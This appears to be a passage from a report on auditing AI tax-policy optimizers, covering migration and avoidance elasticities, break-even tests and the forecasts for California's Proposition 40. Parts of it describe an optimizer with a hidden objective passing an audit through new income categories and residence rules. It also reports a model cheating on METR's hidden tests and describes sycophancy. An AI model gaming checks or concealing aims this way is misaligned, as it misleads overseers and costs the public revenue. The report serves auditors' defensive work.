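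The size of the territory matters for a similar reason. Someone can leave a Swiss canton by moving to the next town, but leaving the United States means changing country. Kleven and colleagues note that the elasticity would approach infinity for a tiny territory and zero for the whole world. They warn that mobility elasticities "are not structural parameters", meaning that they aren't fixed facts about people and can't be assumed to hold from one setting to another. But size doesn't explain everything, since their survey also reports an elasticity above 3 for the most successful foreign inventors in the United States after the 1986 tax reform.

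For an ordinary national income tax, the most relevant elasticity is the average over all top earners. Suppose 5% of them are foreigners with an elasticity of 1.6 and the rest are citizens with an elasticity of 0.02. The average is about 0.1, and the revenue-maximizing top rate is 68%, only five percentage points lower than without migration. Kleven and colleagues conclude that migration between countries matters little for tax design unless the tax treats foreigners differently. Omitting migration from a simulator may therefore cause little error for a national tax but a large one for the same tax in a canton.

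That conclusion depends on the tiny elasticity for citizens, but the Danish figure of 0.02 measures how readily Danes living abroad came home for a temporary tax cut. An optimizer that proposes raising the top rate from 50% to 73% needs an estimate of how many citizens living at home would leave because of a large, permanent increase. Citizens may be just as reluctant to leave as they are to return, but the Danish study didn't test that.

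Developers can also estimate a migration response of zero honestly. Kleven and colleagues plotted the share of highly paid foreigners in 25 European countries and the United States against the share of extra income that those foreigners keep after tax. Low-tax countries had no more of them and, if anything, had fewer, because places like Luxembourg and Belgium attract people for other reasons despite high taxes. A developer who fitted a simulator to such data would conclude that taxes don't affect migration, even though the Danish reform clearly affected it.

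### Relabeling, timing, evasion and informal work

The owner of a company can relabel income by taking dividends instead of a salary. Piketty and colleagues looked for relabeling in the long rise of top US incomes. They found that the top 1%'s share grew almost equally with and without capital gains included. If people had merely stopped disguising ordinary income as capital gains when top rates fell, the share would have grown much less with capital gains included. The researchers therefore infer an avoidance elasticity below 0.1. This is useful evidence about one kind of relabeling under past US law, but it gives little idea of what people would do with a new tax category.

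Timing responses are large and easy to see. Americans rushed to sell assets in 1986, before the tax rate on capital gains rose from 20% to 28%, much as high earners later moved income into 1992. The size of the response depends on how much warning people get. A tax announced a year ahead will prompt a much larger response than one imposed overnight, so no single elasticity fits both. A simulator that starts on the day the new rate applies has no warning period.

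The best evidence on tax evasion shows how much of it occurs. Kleven and colleagues describe work by Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman, who matched leaked files from HSBC Switzerland and the law firm Mossack Fonseca to Scandinavian wealth records. The richest 0.01% owned about half of the hidden wealth in the leaks, and the researchers estimate that this group evades about a quarter of the tax it owes by holding assets abroad. They did not estimate how evasion changes with tax rates. A developer can use their figure to set the starting amount of evasion in a simulator but would have to guess how evasion responds to the optimizer's proposals.

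Entry into informal work, such as running a cash business that never reports its income, is even harder to benchmark. Piketty and colleagues write that governments have great difficulty taxing the profits of these businesses, and that no reform could eliminate avoidance where such businesses make up most of the economy. They give no separate elasticity for entry into informal work. An estimate from a country where employers report nearly all wages to the tax office would be a poor substitute in a country where most people sell from market stalls.

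The elasticity of taxable income (ETI) covers part of relabeling, evasion and informal work under existing tax rules, because all three lower the income people report. But it combines them with real reductions in work, and the best tax rate can depend heavily on how much of each there is.

### One total, several top rates

Piketty and colleagues give each of their three channels its own elasticity: $e_1$ for real economic activity, $e_2$ for avoidance and $e_3$ for bargaining over pay. If nobody avoids tax at the outset and everyone's pay equals what they produce, the three add up to the total elasticity $e$.

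A professor who seeks a job offer from another university solely to win a raise from their current one is bargaining in this sense. The raise adds nothing to teaching or research, and someone else has to pay for it. A higher top tax rate makes the raise less valuable, so fewer professors will seek such offers.

The public loses a different amount in each case when a top earner reports a dollar less:

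- If the top earner has worked less, the government loses the tax of $t$ on that dollar.
- If the dollar has turned into a form of income with a lower tax rate $q$, the government loses only $t - q$.
- If the top earner has bargained less, the government loses $t$, but other people gain the whole dollar. The public is better off by $1 - t$.

Weighting these losses by the three elasticities and setting the total equal to the gain from a higher rate gives

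$$t = \frac{1 + q\,a\,e_2 + a\,e_3}{1 + ae}.$$

The formula assumes that pay gained through bargaining comes equally from everyone else and, as before, that the government places no value on an extra dollar for top earners. The table applies the formula to a total elasticity of 0.5 with a Pareto parameter of 1.5.

| Real activity | Avoidance | Bargaining | Best top rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 57% |
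| 0.2 | 0.3, into untaxed income | 0 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.3, into income taxed at 20% | 0 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 83% |

In the two avoidance cases, the government could do better by closing the loopholes. If it taxes every form of income at the same rate, avoidance becomes pointless, the total elasticity falls to 0.2 and the best rate rises to 77%.

Piketty and colleagues favor the last row of the table. In data from 18 rich countries since the 1970s, the income share of the top 1% rose most where top tax rates fell most, which suggests a total elasticity of about 0.5. But the countries that cut top rates the most did not grow faster. If top earners had produced more after the tax cuts, growth should have picked up, so the researchers attribute at least 0.3 of the total to bargaining. Growth depends on so many things, however, that an effect of taxes could easily go undetected, and the researchers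 themselves call the evidence only suggestive.

The gap between 57% and 83% therefore comes mostly from disagreement about why top incomes change. An auditor who knew the total elasticity was exactly 0.5 still couldn't choose between the two rates. An auditor using the survey's range of 0.12 to 0.40 would reject 57%, which implies an elasticity of 0.5, and pass 83%, which implies one of 0.14. Yet if the whole response is a change in real activity, an 83% rate raises about 27% less revenue from the top bracket than a 57% rate does.

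An auditor who knows that a simulator is incomplete can't assume that its optimal rates are too high. Leaving out migration omits an argument against high top rates, but leaving out bargaining, as Zheng and colleagues' game does, omits an argument for them. Bargaining can also lower the best top rate. Piketty and colleagues work through a case based on Japan, with a Pareto parameter of 2 and an elasticity of 0.25, for which the usual formula gives a top rate of 67%. If executives there produce twice as much as they are paid, the best rate is only 33%, because everyone else loses when those executives work less.

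### Moving the gain onto an unchecked margin

An optimizer can exploit a response missing from its simulation without any hidden aim, as income relabeling shows. In a second model, Piketty and colleagues let people turn labor income into capital income at some cost. If nobody could do this, the best tax rate on each kind of income would depend on how strongly that income responds to taxation. Elasticities of 0.25 for labor income and 1 for capital income, for example, would give rates of 73% and 50%. The easier it is to relabel income, the closer together the two rates should be, and if relabeling is free they should be equal. An optimizer whose simulated workers can't relabel income would still propose 73% and 50%, and real taxpayers would relabel labor income as capital income to pay the lower rate.

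An optimizer that secretly aims to enrich top earners could go further by changing the definition of income. Suppose the average top earner has $800,000 above the threshold and pays 73% on it, or $584,000. The optimizer leaves that rate alone but proposes a 20% rate for "performance partnerships", a new legal form that lets people receive pay as a share of profits. The simulator fixes qualifying income at 1% of the $800,000, or $8,000, and doesn't let anyone change that share. The lower rate therefore costs the government $4,240 per top earner in the simulation, less than 1% of what it collects from the bracket.

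The auditor checks the top rate and finds an implied elasticity of 0.25. There is no published estimate of how much income people would move into performance partnerships, because these partnerships don't exist yet. If real top earners moved a quarter of the $800,000 into them, the loss would be $106,000, or 18%.

An optimizer could exploit residence rules in a similar way. The Danish scheme was also open to Danes who had lived abroad for at least three years, and hardly any came back for it. An optimizer might propose a flat tax of 30% for seven years and shorten the required absence to one year. Someone who earns $1.2 million, and would otherwise pay 73% above $400,000 and 30% below, would save $344,000 a year, or about $2.4 million over the seven years. That saving might well justify spending a year in Monaco. In a simulator with a fixed population, nobody leaves, so the shorter absence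 appears to lose no revenue. The Danish elasticity of 0.02 would not help the auditor, because it describes people who had to stay away for three years.

Tax schemes for newcomers have many adjustable settings, and an auditor who checks only the ordinary top rate checks none of them. Kleven and colleagues list eight European countries that offered such a scheme. Most set a minimum income, and the schemes lasted between two and ten years. Some had a flat rate, while others exempted part of a newcomer's income.

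An earnings threshold can favor an industry that the law never mentions. Denmark introduced its scheme mainly out of concern about losing skilled workers, and applied the same rules to every industry. Football clubs benefited far more than most employers because their players earned enough to qualify and moved easily. An optimizer that secretly favored football clubs could have proposed the same rules.

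The optimizer would also have had a respectable argument for these tax breaks. If a government cares only about the revenue it collects from foreigners, and they respond only by moving, the best flat tax on them is $1/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the migration elasticity. With the Danish elasticity of 1.6, that is 38%, counting payroll and sales taxes as well as income tax. Kleven and colleagues note that Denmark's total tax on these foreigners was higher than this, so even a generous scheme may have taxed them too heavily to maximize revenue. The gain comes partly from other countries, which lose the taxpayers, but that loss doesn't affect the score of an optimizer judged on Danish revenue.

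### Break-even elasticities

When there is no reliable estimate of a response, an auditor can calculate the break-even elasticity, which is the size of the response at which the policy's claimed benefit falls to zero. If it is far larger than anything researchers have observed in similar cases, omitting the response probably doesn't matter. If it is small, someone has to defend the assumption that the actual response is smaller still.

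For migration, the calculation needs only one equation. If the number of top earners is proportional to $(1-t)^m$, revenue from the top bracket is proportional to

$$t\,(1-t)^{ae+m}.$$

A move from an old rate $t_0$ to a new rate $t_1$ leaves revenue unchanged when

$$ae + m = \frac{\ln(t_1/t_0)}{\ln\bigl((1-t_0)/(1-t_1)\bigr)}.$$

For an increase from 50% to 73%, the right-hand side is about 0.61. With $a = 1.5$ and $e = 0.25$, the ETI term $ae$ is 0.375, which leaves a break-even migration elasticity of about 0.24.

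| Proposed rate (now 50%) | Claimed revenue gain without migration | Break-even migration elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 0.44 |
| 62.5% | 12% | 0.40 |
| 73% | 16% | 0.24 |
| 85% | 8% | 0.07 |

The first increases bring in most of the money and are the safest. Raising the rate to 62.5% brings in about three quarters of the maximum gain and still raises revenue if the migration elasticity is 0.35. At 73%, the same elasticity would turn the gain into a loss. A government that knew little about migration might reasonably give up four percentage points of claimed revenue for this protection.

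The auditor then has to judge whether an elasticity of 0.24 is plausible. For a national tax on all residents, the small elasticities for citizens suggest it isn't, and an increase to 73% would probably raise revenue. For a Spanish region with an elasticity of 0.85, the same increase would cut revenue from the top bracket by about 31%. American states are harder to judge, because the estimate for millionaires is 0.1 but Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson found 1.8 for star scientists. The break-even elasticity is the same in all these places, but the auditor needs evidence from a similar place to decide whether the actual migration elasticity is above or below it.

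The result also depends on the ETI. The increase to 73% raises revenue only up to a migration elasticity of about 0.01 if $e = 0.40$, the top of the survey's range, but up to 0.43 if $e = 0.12$, the bottom. An optimizer's developers could get a reassuringly high break-even elasticity by choosing a low ETI, so the auditor should calculate it for both ends of the range.

Calculating a separate break-even for each missing response has the same problem as checking settings one at a time. Suppose the real migration elasticity is 0.15, and the simulator also leaves out an avoidance elasticity of 0.1 into untaxed income. The increase to 73% would still raise revenue with either response alone. Together they total 0.15 + 1.5 × 0.1, or 0.30, which is more than the 0.24 the increase can withstand, so the government would lose money. It is safer to calculate how much total response the policy can withstand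 and then check whether all the missing responses together could exceed it.

The test doesn't require an elasticity, which makes it useful for new rules. Suppose the optimizer's output justifies performance partnerships on the grounds that they encourage investment and raise $20,000 in other taxes per top earner. Every dollar in a partnership costs the government 53 cents, so the benefit disappears once the average top earner has about $37,700 in partnerships, which is less than 5% of income above the threshold. Many US businesses changed their legal form for tax reasons after 1986, so the share would likely go higher.

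The residence rule with a one-year absence fails almost as easily. Over seven years, a newcomer attracted by the scheme pays about $2.5 million in tax. A resident who goes abroad for a year and returns to use the scheme costs the government about $3.1 million, including the tax lost during the year away. If the scheme attracts 1,000 newcomers, roughly 800 such residents would cancel the gain.

Nobody can calculate this without first thinking of the year abroad, and an optimizer with a hidden objective has good reason not to mention it. An auditor can start with the lines that a proposal draws between kinds of income, places and dates, and consider how a taxpayer could cross each one. Researchers do this when they look for flaws in their own results. In the Danish study, they thought some of the extra foreigners above the threshold might have replaced foreigners who would have earned slightly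 less. That would have left a dip in the number of foreigners just below the threshold, so they looked for one and found none.

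## Revenue forecasts for California's 2026 billionaire tax

California voters rejected Proposition 40 on 3 November 2026. It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the worldwide wealth of anyone worth over $1 billion who was a California resident on 1 January 2026. That residency date, ten months before the vote, was the measure's most important cutoff. Supporters expected the tax to raise about $100 billion, mostly for health care. Economists at Stanford University's Hoover Institution expected about $30 billion, and a net loss once departing billionaires stopped paying income tax. Human forecasters produced both estimates without AI. They applied the same rate to much the same people and disagreed mainly about how many had left or would leave.

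### From $2.3 trillion to $104 billion

Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, start from the list of billionaires that Forbes magazine keeps. On 1 July 2026, it included 250 Californians with a combined wealth of $2,307 billion. The economists assume that avoidance and evasion of every kind, including moving away, would cost the state 10% of the tax:

$$0.90 \times 0.05 \times \$2{,}307\ \text{billion} \approx \$104\ \text{billion}.$$

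The 5% comes from the ballot text. The wealth figure is fairly reliable, because about 60% of it is in large holdings of listed shares that the owners have to report. The 10% is a judgment. In *California Wealth Tax*, Farka (2026) lists the original reasons for it: a one-time tax gives people no chance to restructure their assets over several years, the residency date leaves little time to move, most of the wealth is in listed shares, and the state could audit each of about 200 taxpayers. These are good reasons to expect a low number, but they don't show that it should be 10%. Supporters of an earlier proposal for an annual wealth tax had assumed 20%, which would lower the forecast here to $92 billion.

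Hoces de la Guardia (2026), in *Reproduction of: California Billionaires*, recalculated the spreadsheet behind the May version of the paper cell by cell. A check like this can catch arithmetic errors, but it can't show whether 10% is right.

Boll and colleagues also give a higher and a lower forecast. Forbes probably misses many people worth between $1 billion and $4.5 billion. If the pattern among richer Californians continued down to $1 billion, the state would have 368 more billionaires than Forbes lists, worth $615 billion in total. Including them, with an assumed 20% evasion rate for this group, raises the forecast to $128 billion. The lower forecast, $89 billion, assumes that Google co-founder Larry Page and three less wealthy billionaires left California in time to avoid the tax.

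The closest evidence on moving comes from Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson, who studied state estate taxes. As Boll and colleagues report, these taxes average 8.25% for billionaires and reduce the number of Forbes 400 members who die in the state by 35%. Scaled down in proportion to a 5% tax, the loss is

$$\frac{5}{8.25} \times 35\% \approx 21\%.$$

Boll and colleagues think this would apply only to a tax announced well in advance. People can plan for an estate tax for decades, but the initiative's final text appeared on 26 November 2025, five weeks before the residency date. Retired billionaires can also move more easily than those who still run a company.

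The forecast would still be $91 billion if the loss were 21% instead of 10%. But an average response predicts revenue poorly when wealth is so concentrated. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin own almost a quarter of all California billionaire wealth. If only those two had left in time, the state would have lost more than 21% of the tax base, even though fewer than 1% of its billionaires had moved.

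### From $109.5 billion to $30 billion

Joshua Rauh and four Hoover colleagues went through the list person by person. They explain the first version of their estimate in Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act*:

1. The supporters' original base of $2.19 trillion, taxed at 5%, gives $109.5 billion.
2. Without three people who had already left California, and without homes, which the tax exempted, the figure is $94.2 billion. Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, who left in 2020, accounts for $12.3 billion of the difference.
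3. Six more billionaires, with $536 billion between them, announced departures before the residency date. Without them, the figure is $67.5 billion.
4. After an allowance for departures that nobody reported, it is about $40 billion.

The last step subtracts $27.5 billion that is not attributed to specific people. The team based this figure on studies of European wealth taxes, which it interprets as implying almost twice the response seen in the announced departures.

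Those studies measure responses to annual taxes. According to Boll and colleagues, both teams use a Swiss estimate in which each percentage point of annual wealth tax drives away about 10% of the tax base. This would suggest a loss of roughly 10% if billionaires treated Proposition 40 as 1% a year for five years, which is its actual payment schedule, or about 50% if they expected to pay 5% every year. The same elasticity can support either team's forecast, depending on what billionaires believed about future taxes.

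The Hoover team later lowered its forecast to about $30 billion, with a range of $28 billion to $36 billion. The revised version discounts revenue for the risk that courts would strike down the tax, and checks the result against the European studies. If it still starts from the $67.5 billion left after the announced departures, the discount is about 56%. In the first version, unreported departures accounted for most of the reduction at this step. Both risks could be real, but it is hard to have much confidence in this step because its main justification changed between versions while the total stayed low.

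### Where the two forecasts part

Boll and colleagues cite Max Ghenis of PolicyEngine, who compared the early forecasts step by step, and Brian Galle and co-authors, who replied to the Hoover study. The later forecasts can be roughly reconciled if the revised Hoover estimate kept the first three steps above.

| Reason for the difference | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Different lists and dates, and the exemption for homes | $21 billion |
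| Six announced departures | $27 billion |
| Litigation risk and unreported departures | $38 billion |
| Boll and colleagues' own 10% allowance | −$12 billion |
| Total gap, from $104 billion to $30 billion | $74 billion |

The first row has little to do with behavior. Boll and colleagues now leave out Ellison as well, but they include billionaires who aren't US citizens, and they measured wealth after it had grown by 12% in six months. That growth kept their headline estimate near $100 billion despite the correction.

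The second row depends mostly on Page and Brin. In remarks that Liberty Lens published, Rauh acknowledged that his team's estimate assumes both gave up California residency in time. California also considers where a person's closest ties are, so a new house in Florida would not have been enough. Rauh mentioned doctors, clubs and pets as possible evidence. According to Boll and colleagues, Page has spent most of his time in Florida since late December 2025 and might have a case, but Brin divided his time between Nevada and California and still worked at Google's parent company in Silicon Valley. The two teams also count from different dates. The Hoover team counts from the announcement on 15 October, which gives billionaires eleven weeks to leave instead of five.

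If the state had accepted that both founders left in time, Boll and colleagues' forecast would have fallen to about $78 billion. An auditor could learn more from these two men's travel records than from more studies of millionaires in Switzerland.

Lawyers disagreed about the court risk. Jared Walczak, writing for the Tax Foundation, called the residency rules "exceptionally vulnerable to legal challenge." Galle, David Gamage and Darien Shanske answered in *Correcting the Record* (2026) that the critics' legal arguments were mostly old ones that courts had rejected many times. A discount is also an odd way to describe this risk. On the Hoover team's figures, the state would have collected $67.5 billion if the courts had upheld the whole tax and nothing if they had struck it down, so a forecast of $30 billion would have been wrong in both cases.

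Neither team had data on unreported departures. People can also stay and report less income, as they did after California raised its top income tax rates in 2012. Farka describes a study by Rauh and Ryan Shyu in which taxpayers' responses eliminated 61% of the expected extra revenue within two years, with over 90% of the loss coming from people who hadn't moved. She concludes that even $40 billion may be optimistic. The study gives some reason to doubt the 10% allowance, though it would be harder for a billionaire to hide a large block of Google shares than for a high earner to postpone a bonus.

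### How long the billionaires stay away

To conclude that the tax would lose money, Rauh and his colleagues also assume that the state permanently loses the income tax that departing billionaires used to pay. They estimate that California's billionaires pay between $3.3 billion and $5.8 billion a year in state income tax. Their revised estimate of the measure's net present value, which adds up all future gains and losses but counts later ones for less, is minus $38.9 billion. Since the wealth tax would bring in about $30 billion, the lost income tax must be worth about $69 billion.

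Boll and colleagues write that the Hoover team's discount rate of 1.5% makes a permanent annual loss worth 67 times the loss in a single year. At that rate, a total loss of $69 billion equals a loss of about $1 billion every year, and about 38 years of such losses would offset $30 billion of wealth tax. This is only a rough reconstruction, because the Hoover team tried many discount rates. With a 3% rate and the same total loss, the offset would take about 19 years, which is still a long time for billionaires to stay away because of a one-time tax.

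The team reports that 85% of its 100,000 simulations gave a negative result. The simulations vary the revenue and the discount rate, but all treat departures as permanent, so the 85% is not the probability that the tax would have lost money.

Benjamin Jaros, one of the Hoover economists, defended the assumption in *Will California's Billionaire Tax Pay Off?* (Paviour, 2026). He argued that what matters is whether billionaires believe the tax will return, and he thought they almost certainly would. There are grounds for that belief, since the measure would have lifted a state constitutional limit on such taxes and, as WFTV reports, Californians voted in the same election to extend an income tax increase on high earners indefinitely.

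But if the tax did return, it would also raise money again. Boll and colleagues object that the Hoover calculation counts the departures that an annual tax might cause but only the revenue of a one-time tax. They estimate that a permanent 1% wealth tax would raise about $20 billion a year at current wealth, or 88% of what it would raise if nobody moved. The Hoover result is more plausible if billionaires leave because they fear future taxes that are never enacted. Boll and colleagues expect such fears to fade and new fortunes to replace those that left. That seems likely over 38 years, though a family that has settled in Florida may have little reason to return after five years.

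The teams also disagree about how much income tax the leavers used to pay. Boll and colleagues estimate that all California billionaires together paid $3 billion a year, and that the four richest paid only $0.27 billion of it. Page and Brin paid no state income tax on their Google wealth in three of the seven years from 2019 to 2025, because they sold no shares and received no dividends. Their departure would therefore reduce wealth tax revenue far more than income tax revenue. In the variant where Page and three others escape the wealth tax, Boll and colleagues assume that Brin, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and one more billionaire leave later. They still estimate an income tax loss of only $0.51 billion a year. Even if that loss lasted forever, its present value at the 1.5% rate would be $34 billion, compared with $89 billion from the wealth tax.

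CalTax's *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion* describes a third forecast, by Walczak. The annual revenue loss he predicts is larger than all the state income tax Boll and colleagues think billionaires pay, though he also counts some sales tax and other effects. Boll and colleagues say he overestimates by a factor of six the income tax that Page, Brin and Zuckerberg owe on their company shares.

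### Identical rates, different forecasters

None of these forecasters was a neutral outsider. Emmanuel Saez gave the campaign unpaid advice on designing the tax and estimating its revenue, according to a disclosure in his paper with Boll and Zucman. Saez, Galle, Gamage and Shanske produced the original $100 billion estimate, and Paviour reports that they also developed the structure of the tax. On the other side, the Hoover Institution is right-leaning, according to Paviour. Its team's page, *Wealth Taxation*, lists a primer on the case against wealth taxes and a newspaper article calling California's a nightmare for the state's finances. CalTax, which publicized Walczak's forecast, opposed the measure.

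Each team's headline number supported the position it had taken in public. Gamage called the Hoover study a "bad faith analysis", but the numbers don't prove that, since economists who sincerely expected billionaires to leave for good would have made similar assumptions. Gamage had asked Jeff Hoopes, a tax researcher, to review both studies. Hoopes said he was skeptical of wealth taxes and agreed that this one would encourage people to leave. He also called legal residency a key uncertainty.

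The tax rate was 5% in every forecast, so an auditor who inspected only the rate would have given them all the same verdict. A more useful check would convert each forecast into the share of the tax that the team expects the state to lose. That share is 10% for Boll and colleagues and, for the Hoover team, about 68% of the $94.2 billion that remains after the corrections for Ellison and the others. The auditor could then ask each team which people and which court rulings make up its share. For the income tax, the auditor could use a break-even duration in much the same way as a break-even elasticity.

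Voters rejected the tax, so the revenue forecasts can't be checked against actual collections. Proposition 40 was losing 52.8% to 47.2% when the Associated Press called the result, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026), and opponents had raised about ten times as much money as supporters. Voters also passed Proposition 42, which bans retroactive taxes and new taxes on financial assets. The union behind Proposition 40 has talked of trying again in 2028, but a new tax would need a new residency date, and billionaires would have had years of warning, so its revenue wouldn't test the 2026 forecasts either.

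The billionaires' later movements may still provide some evidence about whether departures are permanent. Rauh and his colleagues had listed Zuckerberg among the people leaving, but FOX LA's *California Prop. 40 fails* reports that he said before the vote that he would stay for eight years. Page and Brin had begun to cut their ties with the state. If Boll and colleagues are right that departures depend on expected taxes, the ban should make returning more attractive to them, although two men with houses in several states would be a very small sample.

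## Evidence that choosers use the room a range leaves

Nobody appears to have published a case of an AI system exploiting an economic simulator and hiding this from an elasticity-range audit. That is weak reassurance, because existing AI tax planners are research prototypes, and their designers don't report auditing them this way. Such an audit would also be hard to run on some planners. Karten and colleagues could not estimate a single elasticity for the US federal brackets in their simulation, so they tried small changes to the rates and kept the version with the highest welfare.

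The worry about a hidden objective combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that optimizers exploit errors in whatever produces their score, which is well documented. The second is that choosers with permitted discretion use it when they gain from doing so, and there is good evidence for this, particularly from studies of banks. The third is that an AI system would deliberately conceal a hidden objective while designing a policy. There is no direct evidence for this third claim, only observations of AI systems doing other kinds of work.

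### Exploiting errors in the score

The optimizer's curse explains why any search for high scores tends to pick overrated options. Recent AI models also look for errors to exploit. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

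The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in every case. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

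A government that relies on a simulator's revenue forecast is in the situation described in the table's last row, because the simulator counts every gain as a success, including gains that come from its own errors. METR could recognize cheating because its tasks had rules and it could read the model's written reasoning. A tax planner that benefits because simulated workers cannot emigrate breaks no rule, and its output may never mention emigration. METR's finding is strong evidence that capable models exploit errors, but it probably makes exploitation look easier to detect than it would be in a tax simulator.

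The reward used in training can contain errors too. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) point out that developers train language models to give answers that human evaluators rate highly. If evaluators sometimes prefer answers that match their expectations, the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy. Researchers have found the resulting habit of agreeing with users, called sycophancy, in several families of models. A language model that designs taxes could therefore drift toward the rates its user seems to want, even if nobody gave it a hidden objective.

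### Banks that grade their own loans

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its own capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Since 2007, German banks have been able to calculate this requirement with their own risk models, once the supervisor has approved them. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default, and a lower estimate reduces the capital it needs. Under the Basel II formula for corporate loans, with standard assumptions about maturity and losses, a bank that reports a probability of 1% instead of 2% needs about 20% less capital for the loan.

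Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used data on individual German loans to check how banks used this freedom. They conclude that banks systematically underreported risk, and that banks with more to gain did so more. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that actual default rates exceeded predicted rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or five to ten extra defaults in a portfolio of 1,000 loans.

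The financial crisis began soon after the reform, so the models might have predicted too few defaults even if banks had estimated risk honestly. But *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, which uses the German credit register, reports no such error for loans under the traditional approach, where a bank's own estimates don't affect its capital requirement. The crisis affected both groups of loans, so the difference is hard to explain without the incentive, unless the banks happened to have much worse luck with the loans in their models.

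Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied the same incentive without waiting for defaults. Large companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that share one loan. If one bank puts the borrower's probability of default at 2% and another at 1%, the difference must come from the banks, since the borrower is the same. Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital, which have a greater need for low estimates, reported lower risk.

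One innocent explanation is that optimistic banks hold little capital because they believe their loans are safe. But the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for permanent differences between banks, so lasting optimism can't account for it. A bank might still become more optimistic at about the time its capital runs short. The pattern was stronger for large and risky loans, where a lower estimate is worth more, and for opaque loans, where an outsider would have more trouble disputing the estimate.

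In an earlier version of their paper, Plosser and Santos report that the average estimates for a whole portfolio could differ by as much as one percentage point. That difference could raise a typical loan portfolio's Tier 1 capital ratio, a standard measure of a bank's safety, by up to 33%, for example from 9% to 12%. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates those banks charged. This would happen if the banks reported one set of estimates to the regulator and used another to price their loans, but Plosser and Santos conclude only that the estimates contained less information.

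The two studies are strong evidence that institutions shade a number when they gain from it and outsiders can't easily check it. They fit the elasticity-range audit fairly well, because an approved model, like a published range, leaves several answers acceptable. But it is well known that banks want to save capital, while the auditor of a tax optimizer may not know which direction to suspect. A bank's estimates can also eventually be compared with defaults among its thousands of loans, whereas a government that adopts one top rate never finds out what another would have raised. And an optimizer will shade its numbers only if its training, its instructions or some accident gives it a reason to.

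### Pension funds that change the facts behind a number

A pension fund uses a discount rate to calculate what its future payments are worth today. The higher the rate, the less the fund appears to owe. Suppose a fund has $300 million and must pay $1 billion in 20 years. At a discount rate of 5%, the debt is worth $377 million today and the fund has 80% of what it needs. At 7%, the debt is worth $258 million and the fund has 116%.

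Under US accounting rules, public pension funds use the return on their own assets as the discount rate. In most other places, the rate does not depend on what the fund owns, according to the Global Risk Institute. A US public fund can therefore improve its reported position by replacing bonds with shares, which have a higher expected return, even though the pensions it owes stay the same.

*Pension Fund Asset Allocation and Liability Discount Rates* (Andonov, Bauer and Cremers, 2017) compared public and private funds in the United States, Canada and Europe. Among US public funds, those with a larger shortfall per member took more risk and used higher discount rates, as did those with more politicians and elected plan members on their boards. The extra risk was associated with worse investment performance.

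A fund with a large shortfall might gamble to catch up under any accounting rule. The comparison with other countries helps separate this motive from the effect of the rule, because funds in Canada and Europe can also have shortfalls but don't get a higher discount rate by buying riskier assets. It can't isolate the rule completely, because public funds also vary between countries in other ways, such as who sits on their boards and who pays when the money runs out.

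The funds in the pension study chose a flattering discount rate from a range and also changed their investments in a way that justified it. The bank studies don't show this second step. An auditor who looked only at the discount rate might have found it consistent with the fund's assets. A tax optimizer would do something similar if it proposed new deductions and then cited the higher elasticity they cause to justify a lower top rate.

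### Profits inside the accepted range

Transfer pricing, the pricing of trade between parts of the same company, is the closest in form to an elasticity-range audit. Multinationals can shift profit between countries by choosing these prices, so tax authorities require prices that independent companies might have agreed on. A common check accepts a subsidiary's profit margin if it falls within the interquartile range, the middle half of the margins of similar independent companies. *Rethinking Interquartile Ranges* describes this range as the de facto international standard.

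Suppose the accepted range for profit runs from 2% to 6% of sales, with a median of 4%. A subsidiary with $1 billion in sales, in a country that taxes profits at 25%, could report a profit of $20 million instead of $40 million and still pass. If the group reported the other $20 million in a subsidiary taxed at 5%, it would save $4 million in tax every year.

Clear evidence on where companies place their profits inside the range is hard to find. Even if companies clustered at 2%, some might have moved down from 4% to save tax, while others might have earned a margin of 1% and adjusted their prices upward to reach the range. A tax authority couldn't tell the two groups apart without knowing what the companies would have earned at independent prices.

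*Rethinking Interquartile Ranges* criticizes the method because quartiles calculated from a few companies are unreliable. It proposes accepting the full range whenever there are fewer than 27 comparable companies. This would reject fewer honest subsidiaries but give dishonest ones more room. The problem is worst for patents and brands, which can be so specific to one company that no independent agreement is really comparable, just as no published elasticity fits a brand-new tax rule.

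### AI analysts with one dataset

An AI system that estimates an elasticity itself also has to choose a method, and the choice can lead to very different tax rates. Neisser's two income controls, for example, justified top rates of 60% and 90%. Several research groups have given AI agents a dataset and a question and observed which defensible methods they chose.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) asked agents whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They gave each agent one paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration and told it to analyze the data rigorously. They did not tell it to reach a particular result. Each agent then fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

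The pro-immigration agents tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, and the anti-immigration agents tended to report that it lowers support. The two groups' estimates of the change in support differed by an average of 2 points for each percentage point that immigrants add to the population, which is 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The human gap comes from the data that Borjas and Breznau used, and Auspurg and Brüderl dispute that result, so the 72% is weaker evidence than the gap between the agents. Agents with opposing beliefs also disagreed on three other questions, including whether coffee affects health.

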